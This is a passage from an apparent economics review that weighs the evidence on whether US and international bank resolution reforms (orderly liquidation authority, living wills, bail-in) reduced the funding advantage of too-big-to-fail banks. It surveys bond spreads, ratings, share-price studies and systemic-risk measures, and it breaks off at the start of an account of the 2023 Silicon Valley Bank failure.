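The American Economic Association says the estimates run from 2001 to 2023, but the Australian National University, where two of the three researchers work, says they end in 2022. The sample therefore covers at most nine months after the bank failures of March 2023, and perhaps none.

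### Comparing large banks with small ones

In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, compared large and small banks in the same year instead of the same banks over time. GAO collected the yields on US bank holding companies' bonds from 2006 to 2013 and subtracted the yield on Treasury bonds of similar maturity. It controlled for capital, earnings, asset quality and other signs of credit risk. It also controlled for how easily investors could sell the bonds, since big companies' bonds are easier to trade and can pay less interest for that reason alone.

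GAO ran 42 models for each year, using different measures of size, capital, volatility and ease of trading, because there is no agreed way to measure any of these. Each model estimates the difference in borrowing costs between a company with $1 trillion of assets and an otherwise identical one with $10 billion.

| Year | Borrowing cost of the larger company, compared with the smaller one | Models in which the larger company paid less |
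|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 17 to 630 basis points lower | 42 of 42 |
| 2009 | 30 to 628 basis points lower | 42 of 42 |
| 2013 | 196 basis points lower to 63 higher | 12 of 42 |

The evidence that large banks had an advantage during the crisis is strong, although the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The results for 2013 depend heavily on how GAO defined a large bank. When it used total assets, the larger company paid more to borrow. When it counted every company with at least $50 billion of assets as large, the larger company paid 161 to 196 basis points less. When it used the official list of GSIBs, the estimates ranged from 11 basis points less to 36 more. Only 10 of the 42 estimates for 2013 were statistically significant, and the other 32 are compatible with no difference.

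The funding advantage also shrinks when banks become less likely to fail, so even a real reversal wouldn't prove that creditors had stopped expecting rescues.

GAO tested for this by calculating what its 2013 models would predict if banks were as risky as they had been on average in 2008. In most of the models, the larger company again paid less. Fewer models gave that result for 2013 than for 2008, so GAO concluded that expectations of support had probably changed as well. The exercise is partly guesswork, because the relationships in the models might have been different if banks had really been that risky. Some companies in 2013 were at least as risky as the 2008 average on most measures of risk, but none was on several measures of market volatility.

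In comments on GAO's draft, the Treasury Department said the results reflected growing market recognition that Dodd-Frank had ended "too big to fail" as a matter of law. GAO replied that large banks might still borrow more cheaply than smaller ones if credit risk rose, and that it could not tell whether investors had come to expect fewer rescues or fewer failures.

GAO also reviewed 16 earlier studies, which generally found a large advantage during the crisis and a smaller one afterwards. One of them, by the International Monetary Fund, estimated the advantage at roughly 100 basis points in 2009 and 15 in 2013. Some of this research came from people with a stake in the answer. JPMorgan employees wrote one of the 16 studies, and consultants at Oliver Wyman wrote two more for a trade association of the world's largest commercial banks. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2013 that the biggest banks'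 advantage in the bond market had disappeared. This conclusion benefits banks that want to avoid further regulation, but GAO's own models for 2013 give it some support.

### Whether creditors charge more for more risk

The pressure on a bank to be careful depends on how much its spread rises when it takes more risk. In the spread formula, this slope is (1 − b) × L. It doesn't shrink when banks become safer, so measuring it avoids the main problem with the 2013 comparison.

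In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) estimated large banks' funding advantage from unsecured bonds traded between 1990 and 2020. They compared the largest tenth of US financial firms with the rest, using distance to default and several other measures of risk. Before 2012, a 10 percent increase in risk raised the average financial firm's spread by 4.6 percent, but raised the largest firms' spreads by only 0.85 percent. From 2012 to 2020, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

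Size might weaken the link between risk and spreads for reasons unrelated to rescues. A large firm may be more diversified, for example, or find it easier to raise money in a panic. Acharya and colleagues therefore used about 1,800 non-financial companies as a control group. Before 2012, large financial firms' spreads were less sensitive to risk than those of large industrial companies, but after that the difference disappeared. The researchers got similar results when they tested whether a firm's bonds lose value along with its shares, as they should if bondholders expect to bear losses, and whether large firms could take more risk without reducing their debt enough to compensate.

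*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016), an earlier version of the same research, had a different conclusion about the reforms. Its data stop in 2012, and the largest institutions' spreads still don't respond to risk. Berndt and colleagues quote the 2016 version as finding that Dodd-Frank "did not significantly alter investor expectations of future government support". Balasubramnian and Cyree studied subordinated bank bonds (which a bank repays only after its other debts) traded between 2009 and 2011, and found instead that the largest banks' discount shrank after the Act.

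Both studies had little data from after July 2010, and markets were still recovering from the crisis. The FDIC didn't publish its single-point-of-entry strategy for comment until December 2013, and the long-term debt rule took effect in 2017. The 2022 version has eight more years of data, so it better shows how creditors responded after regulators implemented the reforms.

This evidence has its own weaknesses. The financial firms in the sample include insurers and other non-banks. The largest tenth is also a small group, and finding no significant difference between the two groups is weaker evidence than showing that they are the same. More seriously, any other change after 2012 could have contributed to the result, including changes in the profitability of large financial firms, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge.

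The study also examined how spreads moved around government announcements. When Lehman failed in September 2008, the largest financial firms' spreads rose by over 100 basis points more than those of smaller firms. They also fell more than smaller firms' spreads after the rescue of Bear Stearns and after Congress approved a bailout fund. This pattern was mostly absent in March and April 2020, when the government responded to the Covid-19 pandemic with even larger support programs. After the Federal Reserve's March 23 announcement, the largest firms' spreads moved differently from those of smaller firms, but not from those of large industrial companies.

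Two problems weaken the pandemic as a test. The government was supporting the whole economy in 2020, so industrial companies also benefited from the announcements and are a poor control group. Banks were also much better capitalized than in 2008, and investors who saw little chance of a large bank failing would have had little reason to react to signs of a rescue, whatever they believed about OLA.

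### Whether banks became riskier or less valuable

This evidence depends on measuring risk correctly. After the crisis, the market value of large banks' shares fell sharply relative to the book value in their accounts. As Acharya and colleagues recount, Sarin and Summers (2016) attribute this to lower profits and franchise value, which they trace to heavier regulation. Franchise value is what a bank's future business is worth beyond the assets it already owns. A bank with good prospects can sell new shares or find a buyer when it gets into trouble, so losing franchise value can make it riskier even as the capital in its accounts grows. Creditors would then charge more even if they thought a rescue was as likely as before.

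The Financial Services Forum says it is "not possible to conclude" that large banks have become more likely to default, because they hold so much more capital and cash. But accounting capital doesn't include franchise value, so these figures don't rule out a higher risk of default.

*Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks*, by Atkeson, d'Avernas, Eisfeldt and Weill (2018), gives another explanation for the same fall in value. According to Berndt and colleagues' summary, they estimate that the loss of bailout subsidies reduced a typical US bank's market-to-book ratio by 23 percent. A bank that pays more for its debt earns less for its shareholders, so its shares should be worth less. Both sides would therefore expect market values to fall, so the fall can't settle the dispute.

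Berndt and colleagues have a better reply than the Forum's. They calculate distance to default from market prices, so a bank that has lost franchise value is already closer to default by their measure. They find that creditors charge more even at the same distance to default.

Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, tests the rival explanation more directly. He estimates a bank's chance of default from the prices of put options that pay off when its share price collapses. Dividing the spread by this chance gives the loss creditors expect if the bank defaults, allowing for a possible rescue. With a 1 percent chance of default, for example, a spread of 10 basis points implies an expected loss of 10 percent, and a spread of 30 basis points implies 30 percent.

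The chance of default returned to its pre-crisis level after 2010, but spreads stayed high. The loss creditors expected in a default was about 10 percent before the crisis and 40 percent during it. It was still near 30 percent for much of the 2010s and about 20 percent by 2020. Falasconi checked whether thin trading in options and default insurance could explain the increase and found that correcting for it made little difference after 2010.

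This calculation still doesn't isolate rescue expectations, because banks respond to them. A bank that loses its subsidy borrows less, which makes it safer. Falasconi therefore built a model in which each possible cause affects spreads and default risk differently. If a bank's assets get worse, its spread and its chance of default rise together. If a rescue becomes less likely, the spread rises but the chance of default falls. Tighter capital rules reduce both. He fitted the model to US data and divided the increase in spreads from before 2008 to after 2010 among these causes as follows.

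| Cause | Effect on the average spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Lower chance of a rescue | +28 |
| Weaker bank fundamentals, such as poorer assets | +18 |
| Tighter capital requirements | −12 |
| Total | +34 |

On these figures, banks' weaker condition explains a good part of the higher spreads, but the lower chance of a rescue explains more. Falasconi also estimates that banks' debt fell by about 3 percentage points as a share of their assets, and attributes about half of the fall to lower rescue expectations. If so, the changed expectation made banks safer, though the result partly reflects the model's assumption that banks choose their debt optimally.

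The division also depends on simplifications. Falasconi represents a decade of new regulation by raising a single capital requirement from 8 to 10.5 percent. If the reforms also made banks safer in other ways, the model could wrongly attribute some of that effect to lower rescue expectations.

Investors may also have learned from the crisis that an apparently healthy bank can collapse. They would then charge more at the same distance to default, and Berndt and colleagues would interpret this as a loss of faith in rescues unless investors became equally nervous about other companies. Falasconi's method is less exposed to this problem because investors who had become more afraid of a sudden bank collapse should also have paid more for put options, which would have raised his estimate of the chance of default.

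### What rating agencies and investors said

Rating agencies explain their decisions, so they provide evidence about motives that prices can't provide. An agency that expects a government to support a bank may rate the bank higher than its own finances justify, and the difference is called uplift. The three largest agencies all included government support in their ratings of big banks during the crisis.

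GAO reports that after Dodd-Frank passed, Fitch and Moody's lowered the government support they assumed for eight of the largest US bank holding companies and stopped assuming any for several large regional banks. They cited the FDIC's new resolution power and the government's reduced willingness to help a failing bank. In November 2013 Moody's removed the remaining ratings uplift for government support from the eight parent companies, mainly because regulators had made substantial progress on the single point of entry resolution strategy. Moody's expected that the FDIC could now impose losses on a parent's creditors while keeping the important subsidiaries running.

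Moody's kept the uplift for the bank subsidiaries' senior debt because it still thought a disorderly failure there could spread to the rest of the financial system. It therefore distinguished between creditors the FDIC's plan exposes to losses and those the plan protects. A general belief that banks had become safer, or that politicians had turned against bailouts, wouldn't by itself explain this distinction.

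The other agencies moved more slowly. In March 2014 Fitch expected to remove its support assumption for several of the largest banks within one or two years. Standard & Poor's had made no change by June 2014, but it had warned that it might and said it would consider how much long-term debt the parent companies were required to hold. All three agencies told GAO that they still assumed support because they had doubts about whether the government could resolve one of the largest banks. By 2019, uplift had disappeared from big banks' ratings, according to Berndt and colleagues, who used data from Moody's.

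Ratings matter to a bank even when bond investors ignore them. Many derivatives contracts require a bank to post more collateral if its rating falls, and several of the largest banks estimated that a downgrade could require them to post an extra $1 billion to $4 billion. Some investment funds also can't buy bonds below a minimum rating.

The ten investment firms GAO interviewed, including three that each managed over $1 trillion, gave similar reasons for changing their views. They generally said that progress on OLA and stricter standards for large banks were among the most important influences on how much government support they expected. Many gave less weight to living wills. Several considered the FDIC's process credible for a single large failure, but two doubted it would work if several banks failed at once. Two investors also said politicians might insist on losses for a bank's creditors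 even if the government rescued it. Creditors who expect such losses would charge more even if they thought officials would never use OLA.

The same firms generally told GAO that their views on government support did not affect their investment decisions. Some thought future support was too uncertain to take into account. These answers count somewhat against the theory that OLA disciplines banks through bond prices, because investors like these should be setting those prices. However, GAO did not choose the ten firms to be representative, and investors may not know exactly what influences the prices they will pay.

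### How much of the change OLA can explain

Market prices provide fairly good evidence that creditors came to expect fewer rescues, but much weaker evidence that OLA was the reason, partly because of the timing. In Falasconi's estimates, the chance of a rescue was about 94 percent before 2008 and dropped around the collapse of Lehman, almost two years before OLA existed. It fell further, to 75 percent, between the announcement of the Dodd-Frank reforms in 2009 and their enactment in July 2010. Creditors had already seen at Lehman that they could lose their money without any new law, so OLA can't explain the whole decline.

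The later years are harder to interpret. Falasconi finds that the chance of a rescue stayed at 75 percent through 2013 and then gradually recovered to about 85 percent. If OLA were the main cause, one might expect the chance to keep falling as regulators made the power more practical. Berndt and colleagues find that the chance of *no* rescue roughly doubled at first and later rose further, which fits the gradual progress on OLA better. Both studies find that expectations of a rescue fell, but they differ on when.

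Berndt and colleagues' model also doesn't distinguish a bail-in under OLA from an ordinary bankruptcy. It assumes that the two have similar effects on senior bondholders, so it can't be used to separate creditors who fear another Lehman from creditors who trust the FDIC's plan. Berndt and colleagues note that doing so would require prices both for bonds that regulators can bail in and for bonds that they can't.

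Such bonds exist in Europe. Acharya and colleagues describe a study of 37 European banks by Lindstrom and Osborne (2020), which found that senior bail-in bonds paid higher spreads than comparable bonds without that feature, and that their spreads responded more to the bank's risk. Investors can evidently price the threat of a bail-in, though these banks were subject to European law, not OLA.

In the United States, the closest equivalent is to compare the spreads of a bank's parent company and its subsidiaries. If investors believed that single point of entry would impose losses only on the parent's creditors, the parent's spread should have risen relative to the subsidiaries'. Afonso, Blank and Santos (2018) found that the gap had not changed since the FDIC announced the strategy, and concluded that investors remained skeptical of the reforms.

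This is the most direct price test of OLA, and its result is unfavorable. It may still have missed a real change in expectations, because the effect on prices could be tiny when banks are healthy. Suppose a bank has a 0.2 percent annual chance of failing, and its parent's bondholders would lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue. If the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13 percent, as in the published estimates, and the subsidiaries' creditors remain fully protected, the gap widens by only about 1 basis point.

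## Comparisons between banks: funding costs and risk-taking after resolution reform

Large US banks pay more to borrow, at a given level of risk, than they did before 2008. To judge whether resolution reform caused this, researchers need to know what these banks would have paid without it. They cannot observe that, so they estimate it from banks that the reforms affected less or not at all.

Such comparisons have tested whether reform raised banks' funding costs, whether it led each bank to take less risk, and whether it made the financial system safer. Any of these can happen without the others. A bank might pay more for its funding, charge its borrowers more and take the same risks as before. Or banks might become individually safer while crises spread more easily between them, because creditors who expect losses withdraw their funding sooner.

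### How to build a comparison

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose large banks' funding costs fall from 3 to 2.4 percent after a reform, while small banks' costs fall from 3.1 to 2.3 percent. Large banks' costs fell by 0.6 percentage points and small banks' by 0.8, so the estimated effect of the reform is a 0.2-point (20 basis point) increase in large banks' costs, even though they pay less than before. The estimate is right only if both groups' costs would have fallen by the same amount without the reform, which is doubtful when comparing banks like JPMorgan with local lenders.

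Researchers use synthetic control to find a closer match. For each affected bank, they choose a weighted mix of unaffected banks, say 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another, that resembled it before the reform. The estimated effect is the gap that later opens between the bank and this mix. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, researchers repeat the calculation for each unaffected bank as if the reform had applied to it. If the reform had a real effect, the affected bank's gap should be larger than nearly all of the others.

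OLA is hard to study with either method because it became law for the whole industry at once, with no list of covered companies. The living-will requirement allows a cleaner comparison because it had a size threshold and staggered deadlines.

### Living wills and the cost of funding

In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), Cetorelli and Traina apply synthetic control to 159 listed US banks between 2009 and 2016, 23 of which had to file living wills. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets first filed in July 2012, those with at least $100 billion in July 2013, and the rest by December 2013. These staggered deadlines help separate the effect of living wills, which should appear in each group after its own deadline, from unrelated shocks, which would probably hit all the groups at once.

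The outcome they measure is a bank's average cost of funding, counting shareholders' money as well as debt:

cost of capital = (E/V × cost of equity) + (B/V × cost of other debt) + (D/V × cost of deposits)

Here E is equity, D is deposits, B is all other debt and V is the total. The bank's accounts show what it pays on deposits and other debt. The cost of equity is harder to measure, because a bank doesn't promise its shareholders any particular return. Cetorelli and Traina infer it from share prices and analysts' profit forecasts. If investors pay $100 for a share that analysts expect to earn $10 a year forever, they are apparently content with a 10 percent return.

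After the deadlines, the 23 banks' funding cost about 22 basis points a year more than that of their synthetic twins, or about 10 percent of their total funding costs, and the gap widened over time. The cost of equity rose most clearly, by about 80 basis points. The cost of other debt rose slightly, but the estimate is imprecise. The cost of deposits didn't measurably change. Deposit insurance protects most depositors with or without a living will, so a change would have suggested that the method was picking up something other than rescue expectations.

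Costs also rose more at banks that scored higher on two measures of systemic importance in 2011, though each measure explains only about a fifth of the variation between banks. The table gives the estimates for the eight GSIBs and for Discover, a credit card company.

| Bank | Rise in funding cost (basis points) | Assets in 2011 ($ billion) | Implied cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | 88 | 69 | 0.6 |
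| Citigroup | 76 | 1,874 | 14.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 51 | 924 | 4.7 |
| Bank of America | 43 | 2,137 | 9.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 32 | 750 | 2.4 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 | 2,266 | 6.1 |
| Wells Fargo | 9 | 1,314 | 1.2 |
| State Street | 3 | 216 | under 0.1 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 1 | 326 | under 0.1 |

The last column sums to about $42 billion a year across all 23 banks, which Cetorelli and Traina interpret as the subsidy that living wills removed. Citigroup accounts for a third of it, so the total depends heavily on how good Citigroup's synthetic twin is.

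The GSIBs' costs rose by about 30 basis points on average and the other 15 banks' by about 18, as expected if the GSIBs had a larger subsidy to lose. But the largest rise was at Discover, which few people would call too big to fail, and two GSIBs had almost no rise. Something besides lost rescue expectations probably affected these estimates.

Banks knew about the requirement well before they had to file. Regulators approved the final rule in October 2011, and investors could have reacted then. When Cetorelli and Traina assume that everyone responded at the announcement, they find a similar but weaker effect. They think banks had little reason to change much before the deadlines, since complying was costly.

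### Why the comparison banks may not be good enough

No US bank comparable to JPMorgan was exempt from living wills. In the published version of their study, *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2021), Cetorelli and Traina report that the ten smallest banks with living wills averaged about $90 billion in assets, compared with about $30 billion for the ten largest without them. Weighting the exempt banks to create synthetic twins only partly solves this problem. In the 2018 version, the average market value was about $41 billion for the banks with living wills and $9 billion for their synthetic twins.

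Before the reform, the two groups' total funding costs were almost equal, at 2.00 and 1.99 percent. But the banks with living wills had a cost of equity of about 10 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the twins, and their assets were riskier by regulators' measure. The match is also based on only three years, 2009 to 2011, when banks were still recovering from the crisis. Two groups that happened to have the same costs in those years might have diverged even without the reform.

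Large banks also faced stress tests and tighter capital and liquidity rules over the same period. Those rules can raise the average cost of funding even if investors' expectations of rescues don't change, because equity costs more than debt. Equity made up about 11 percent of the banks' funding, so an 80-basis-point rise in its cost adds only about 9 basis points to the average. But Cetorelli and Traina also find that the banks' leverage fell by about 1.5 percent relative to their twins by the end of the period. Moving about 1.5 percent of a bank's funding from debt that costs 1 percent to equity that costs 10 percent adds roughly another 14 basis points, for a total of about 22. The calculation is rough, partly because the fall in leverage came late, but it suggests that more than half of the increase could come from banks using more equity.

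The 80-point rise in the cost of equity is harder to attribute to capital rules. Shares in a bank with less debt are safer, so investors should accept a lower return on them. However, the estimate depends on how Cetorelli and Traina forecast profits. They assume that, beyond the years analysts cover, each bank's profitability gradually returns to the industry's median. Suppose investors instead expect regulation to hold a large bank's profits down permanently, and pay only $90 for a share that Cetorelli and Traina would forecast to earn $10 a year. The estimated cost of equity would then be 11 percent, even though investors had only become more pessimistic about profits. The same dispute over lost franchise value complicates the evidence from debt prices.

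In the 2021 version, Cetorelli and Traina add a test that avoids this problem. They compare interest rates on 22,199 new debt issues by banks with living wills and 115,636 by other US financial firms. After the announcement, the spread over Treasury bonds rose by about 20 basis points at the banks with living wills, relative to the others. This makes it more likely that creditors did start charging more, though the test can't separate the effect of living wills from that of other changes affecting large banks after 2011, including progress on OLA.

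In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Cetorelli and Traina call 22 basis points a lower bound on the lost subsidy. They argue that living wills should also make banks safer, and that safer banks pay less for funding. The lower bound would hold if living wills were the only difference between the two groups, but if other rules also raised large banks' costs, the true effect of living wills could be smaller than 22 basis points.

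### Share prices in 19 countries

Another approach is to compare countries that adopted resolution regimes with countries that didn't. Giacomini and colleagues do this for 1,544 listed banks in 19 countries from 2002 to 2021 in *Do Bank Resolution Reforms Reduce the Perception of Too-Big-To-Fail?*, a study presented at the European Banking Authority. Eight of the countries, including the United States from 2010, had fully adopted powers to transfer a failing bank's business, bail in its creditors and temporarily stop trading partners from canceling contracts. Giacomini and colleagues count the five biggest banks in each country as large.

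Giacomini and colleagues measure the government's implicit guarantee using stock returns, which are available for many small banks whose debt rarely trades. For each bank and year, they use 52 weekly returns to estimate what shareholders should have earned, given how the stock moves with six common risk factors, such as the overall market. Alpha is the actual return minus this estimate. If the risk factors imply a return of 8 percent and shareholders got 6, alpha is −2 percentage points. They interpret a negative alpha as a sign of the guarantee, because shareholders will accept a lower return if they expect the government to absorb some of the losses in a disaster. They also adjust returns for leverage, since most banks reduced their debt over these years.

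Before reform, alpha was negative on average for banks of all sizes. Full adoption of a resolution regime raised it by about 4.6 percentage points a year at smaller banks, relative to banks in countries that hadn't adopted one. It didn't change significantly at large banks. The results were similar when only global systemically important banks counted as large, and when the countries were split by region. In the United States and Canada, alpha rose by 4.9 points at smaller banks and didn't change significantly at large ones.

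If this is right, resolution reform mostly failed in its aim, because investors decided that governments would let smaller banks fail but would still protect the biggest. Reform might even have widened the large banks' advantage over their competitors.

Countries choose whether to adopt these regimes, and their reasons might also affect bank shares. Giacomini and colleagues therefore use only the variation in reform predicted by a country's number of past banking crises, on the theory that voters who remember bailouts demand laws against them. They again find an effect only at smaller banks. This approach is valid only if past crises affect bank shares solely through reform, which is a strong assumption because investors remember crises too.

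The null result for large banks is slightly less firm than it sounds. When Giacomini and colleagues measure reform with an index of each country's progress instead of a yes-or-no measure, alpha rises with reform at large banks too, about half as fast as at smaller ones. The sample also has only five large banks per country at any time, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

The estimated effect at smaller banks is suspiciously large. According to Cetorelli and Traina, Gandhi and Lustig (2015) estimated that a guarantee lowered large US banks' cost of equity by a bit under 2 percentage points. Smaller banks have less reason to expect a rescue, so it would be odd if they had lost more than twice that. The US data may partly explain the result. The years before the American reform include the 2008 crash and the years after include the recovery, so banks in countries with milder crises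 may be a poor guide to how American bank shares would have performed without the reform.

### Why share prices and debt prices can disagree

Berndt and colleagues found that large US banks' creditors came to expect fewer rescues, while Giacomini and colleagues found no such change among shareholders. Both could be correct, partly because they use different comparisons. Berndt and colleagues compare the same banks before and after the crisis, so their estimate includes any worldwide drop in creditors' confidence in rescues after Lehman. Giacomini and colleagues compare countries with and without reform, which removes any worldwide change from their estimate. On this reading, large banks lost some of their funding advantage, but the new laws weren't the main reason.

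A rescue might protect bondholders in full and still wipe out shareholders, as Berndt and colleagues assume in their model. Replacing rescues with bail-ins would then expose bondholders to losses if the bank failed, but would change very little for shareholders. More expensive debt would still hurt shareholders by reducing profits, but the share price could fall once to reflect this, and the shares could then earn a normal return.

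That fall creates a further problem for alpha. Suppose investors start demanding 10 percent a year from a bank's shares instead of 9. The price has to drop before the shares can offer the higher return, so shareholders do badly in the year when the guarantee disappears. Alpha falls that year, and the method wrongly indicates a bigger guarantee. If investors gradually stopped expecting rescues of large banks as regulators made OLA more practical, these price drops could have hidden OLA's effect for years.

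Alpha is also very noisy. Cetorelli and Traina used analysts' forecasts instead of past returns for this reason, quoting the economist Edwin Elton's remark that "realized returns are a very poor measure of expected returns". They found that large banks' cost of equity rose relative to smaller US banks', nearly the opposite of what Giacomini and colleagues found. Some of the conflict comes from how the studies define a large bank, since most of the 23 banks with living wills are outside the American top five. But the two studies can't both be right about the very biggest banks unless one of their measures reflects something else.

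### The international evidence on bail-in

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, concluded in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) that systemically important banks' funding advantages had fallen since 2012 but were still at least as high as before the crisis. The advantages tended to be smaller in countries that had gone further with resolution reform. The FSB warned against attributing the fall since 2012 to the too-big-to-fail reforms, since low interest rates and other new rules could also have contributed.

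The consultation version, the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), has more detail on bail-in. It reports that since 2014, insuring parent companies' debt against default has become more expensive relative to insuring their subsidiaries' debt, as it should if investors expect authorities to use single point of entry. Afonso, Blank and Santos found no such change in the United States, but the FSB's sample covers banks in many countries, so the two results don't directly conflict.

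Debt that regulators can bail in also pays more interest than similar debt that they can't, and the difference is larger at riskier banks. That could make a bank more careful, but the pressure seems to weaken in good times. Research by Lewrick, Serena and Turner (2019), which the FSB cites, found that when investors are eager to take risks, the extra interest at weaker banks becomes indistinguishable from that at stronger ones. Banks may therefore feel the least pressure during booms, when they have the most opportunity to take risks.

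European researchers have also studied price movements in the days around bail-in news. The FSB reports that earlier studies, including one by Schäfer and colleagues (2017), generally found that investors reacted as though rescues had become less likely. The FSB's own evaluation added later events, such as the 2017 resolution of Banco Popular, and most of these caused no unusual price movement. Investors may already have expected bail-ins by then, or they may have learned nothing from individual cases about what would happen to a much bigger bank.

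European investors had some reason to doubt that they would have to bear a failing bank's losses. Since 2016, EU law has barred governments from rescuing a bank until its investors have absorbed losses equal to 8 percent of its balance sheet. Dewatripont (2024) writes that authorities had still not applied this rule, finding loopholes instead, because they feared for financial stability. A study that counts these countries as having adopted bail-in is therefore measuring the effect of a law that officials kept avoiding.

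### Whether banks took less risk

A bank that loses its subsidy should become more careful because of pressure from its creditors. But the bank's owners also value the subsidy and would lose it if the bank failed, so removing it gives them less reason to avoid failure. Higher funding costs may also push the bank toward riskier loans that pay more.

Giacomini and colleagues test which effect is stronger, using distance to default as their measure of risk. After reform, distance to default rose by more than half a standard deviation at smaller banks, which means they became considerably safer. At large banks it rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the increase was significant under only one of the two statistical methods, at the weak 10 percent level. So the banks that seemed to become safer were the ones that seemed to lose their guarantee, as the theory of creditor discipline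 predicts.

These two findings support each other less than they appear to, because alpha and distance to default both depend on share prices. If smaller banks' shares did well for some unrelated reason, such as recovery from the crisis, alpha would rise and the banks would also look further from default. Distance to default can also rise because a bank made safer loans, because regulators made it hold more capital, or because the economy improved, so a rise doesn't show that the bank chose to take less risk.

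The evidence on capital has a similar weakness. In the FSB's comparison, banks had capital equal to about 12 percent of their risk-weighted assets in 2011, whether or not they were systemically important. By 2018 the figure was about 16 percent at GSIBs and at domestically important banks, and lower at banks outside the reforms. Moody's estimate of the average chance of default fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent for GSIBs and stayed at about 0.9 percent for other banks. Neither difference between the groups was generally statistically significant. Regulators also required the biggest banks to hold more capital, so even a significant difference in capital would show little about creditor discipline. The fall in leverage that Cetorelli and Traina found shows little about it for the same reason.

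Lending decisions bear more directly on the theory. The FSB looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one large borrower. Until 2012, borrowers' average credit rating was falling at both GSIBs and other banks. It then stabilized at GSIBs but kept falling at the others, a statistically significant difference. GSIBs had also charged lower interest rates than other banks before 2012. That gap later narrowed, which is consistent with GSIBs losing cheap funding and passing on some of the cost.

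This is probably the best evidence here that the largest banks changed their behavior. But syndicated loans make up only about a tenth of the average GSIB's lending, and closer supervision, rather than fear of losing a rescue, could explain the change. GSIBs didn't reduce lending as a share of assets compared with other banks. Nor did they become obviously simpler to wind down. They averaged 1,203 subsidiaries across 44 jurisdictions, although subsidiary counts are a crude measure of complexity.

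The FSB's results and those of Giacomini and colleagues differ on which banks became safer. The FSB mostly compared the largest banks with others, so any improvement that reform brought to both groups would cancel out. Giacomini and colleagues compared banks across countries and could detect an improvement at smaller banks, but their sample included few large ones. Neither study can rule out a modest effect of resolution reform on the risks that the largest banks take.

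### Whether the financial system became safer

Safer banks don't guarantee a safer system, because resolution could spread a crisis. Creditors who see losses at one bank may run from others, and banks that hold each other's debt pass losses along. *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk* (Beck, Radev and Schnabel, 2020) looks for such contagion among 760 banks in 22 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 22 by counting the features of its resolution regime, such as whether officials can replace a bank's managers or set up a bridge bank.

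Their measure of a bank's contribution to systemic risk is ΔCoVaR. Suppose the banking system's loss on the worst day in a hundred is 3 percent when a particular bank is doing normally and 5 percent when that bank is in severe trouble. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 2 percentage points, which is close to the sample average. It measures how closely trouble at the bank is associated with trouble in the system, but not which causes the other.

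Beck and colleagues compare how this measure changed in the week after seven system-wide shocks. Four were negative, including the collapse of Lehman and the turmoil around Greece's bailout in May 2010. Three calmed markets, including Mario Draghi's 2012 promise that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. They control for bank size and leverage and for economic conditions in each country.

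In countries with fuller resolution regimes, systemic risk rose more after bad shocks and fell more after good ones. After the Greek bailout, for example, systemic risk rose by about 0.63 points on average. The rise was about 0.22 points larger in a country whose resolution regime scored 12, such as South Korea, than in one whose regime scored 8, such as Spain.

Shocks to a single bank had no such effect. When Deutsche Bank announced a surprise loss of €6.8 billion in January 2016, systemic risk rose less at European banks in countries with fuller regimes. The same happened after Société Générale discovered a rogue trader's huge losses in 2008. After the sale of Bear Stearns and the resolution of Portugal's Banco Espírito Santo, the strength of the regime made no significant difference. These results fit Volcker's worry about several banks failing at once.

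The findings are weaker evidence about bail-in than they first seem. No country in the sample had a bail-in framework during the first three bad shocks, and few had one during the fourth. The United States already had one of the highest scores before 2008 because of its powers over ordinary insured banks, but those powers didn't cover Lehman. The results may therefore reflect other differences between countries with long-established regimes and the rest, such as how closely their banks are connected to world markets. Beck and colleagues try to rule this out by controlling for each bank's earlier contribution to systemic risk and by using past crises to predict reform. The pattern survives both checks, though they describe the second as weak support on its own.

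They also measure what happens after a shock, not whether resolution regimes make shocks rarer by discouraging risk beforehand. A regime could make crises somewhat worse and still be worth having if it prevented enough of them.

The FSB takes a more favorable view, concluding in 2021 that the reforms had reduced systemic risk and brought net benefits to society. But apart from the crisis itself, market-based measures of systemic risk were broadly stable from 2000 to 2019, so they don't show a system much safer than it was in the early 2000s. The FSB also found that other lenders, including nonbanks, took over some of the business that the biggest banks gave up, which moved some of the risk out of banking. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (Hellwig 2021), a critique of the consultation version of the FSB's report, argues that the FSB paid too little attention to how parts of the financial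 system depend on each other. Hellwig also thinks that resolving a systemically important bank is still not viable, because politicians haven't accepted bail-in or the single-point-of-entry strategy.

Beck and colleagues add that if bail-ins spread losses in a general crisis, the threat to use them in such a crisis may not be credible. This could also weaken the discipline that resolution is supposed to create in normal times.

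## Case evidence: the bank failures of 2023

Two large American banks and Credit Suisse, a GSIB, failed within ten days in March 2023. American and Swiss officials had the legal power to impose heavier losses on creditors than they did. The failures show how officials behaved when they had to choose between imposing losses and calming a panic, although OLA did not govern any of them.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

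Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, with $209 billion of assets. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run* (Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, 2023) puts the uninsured share of SVB's deposits at 94 percent, against an average of 39 percent at the banks studied. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10, when customers were about to withdraw another $100 billion.

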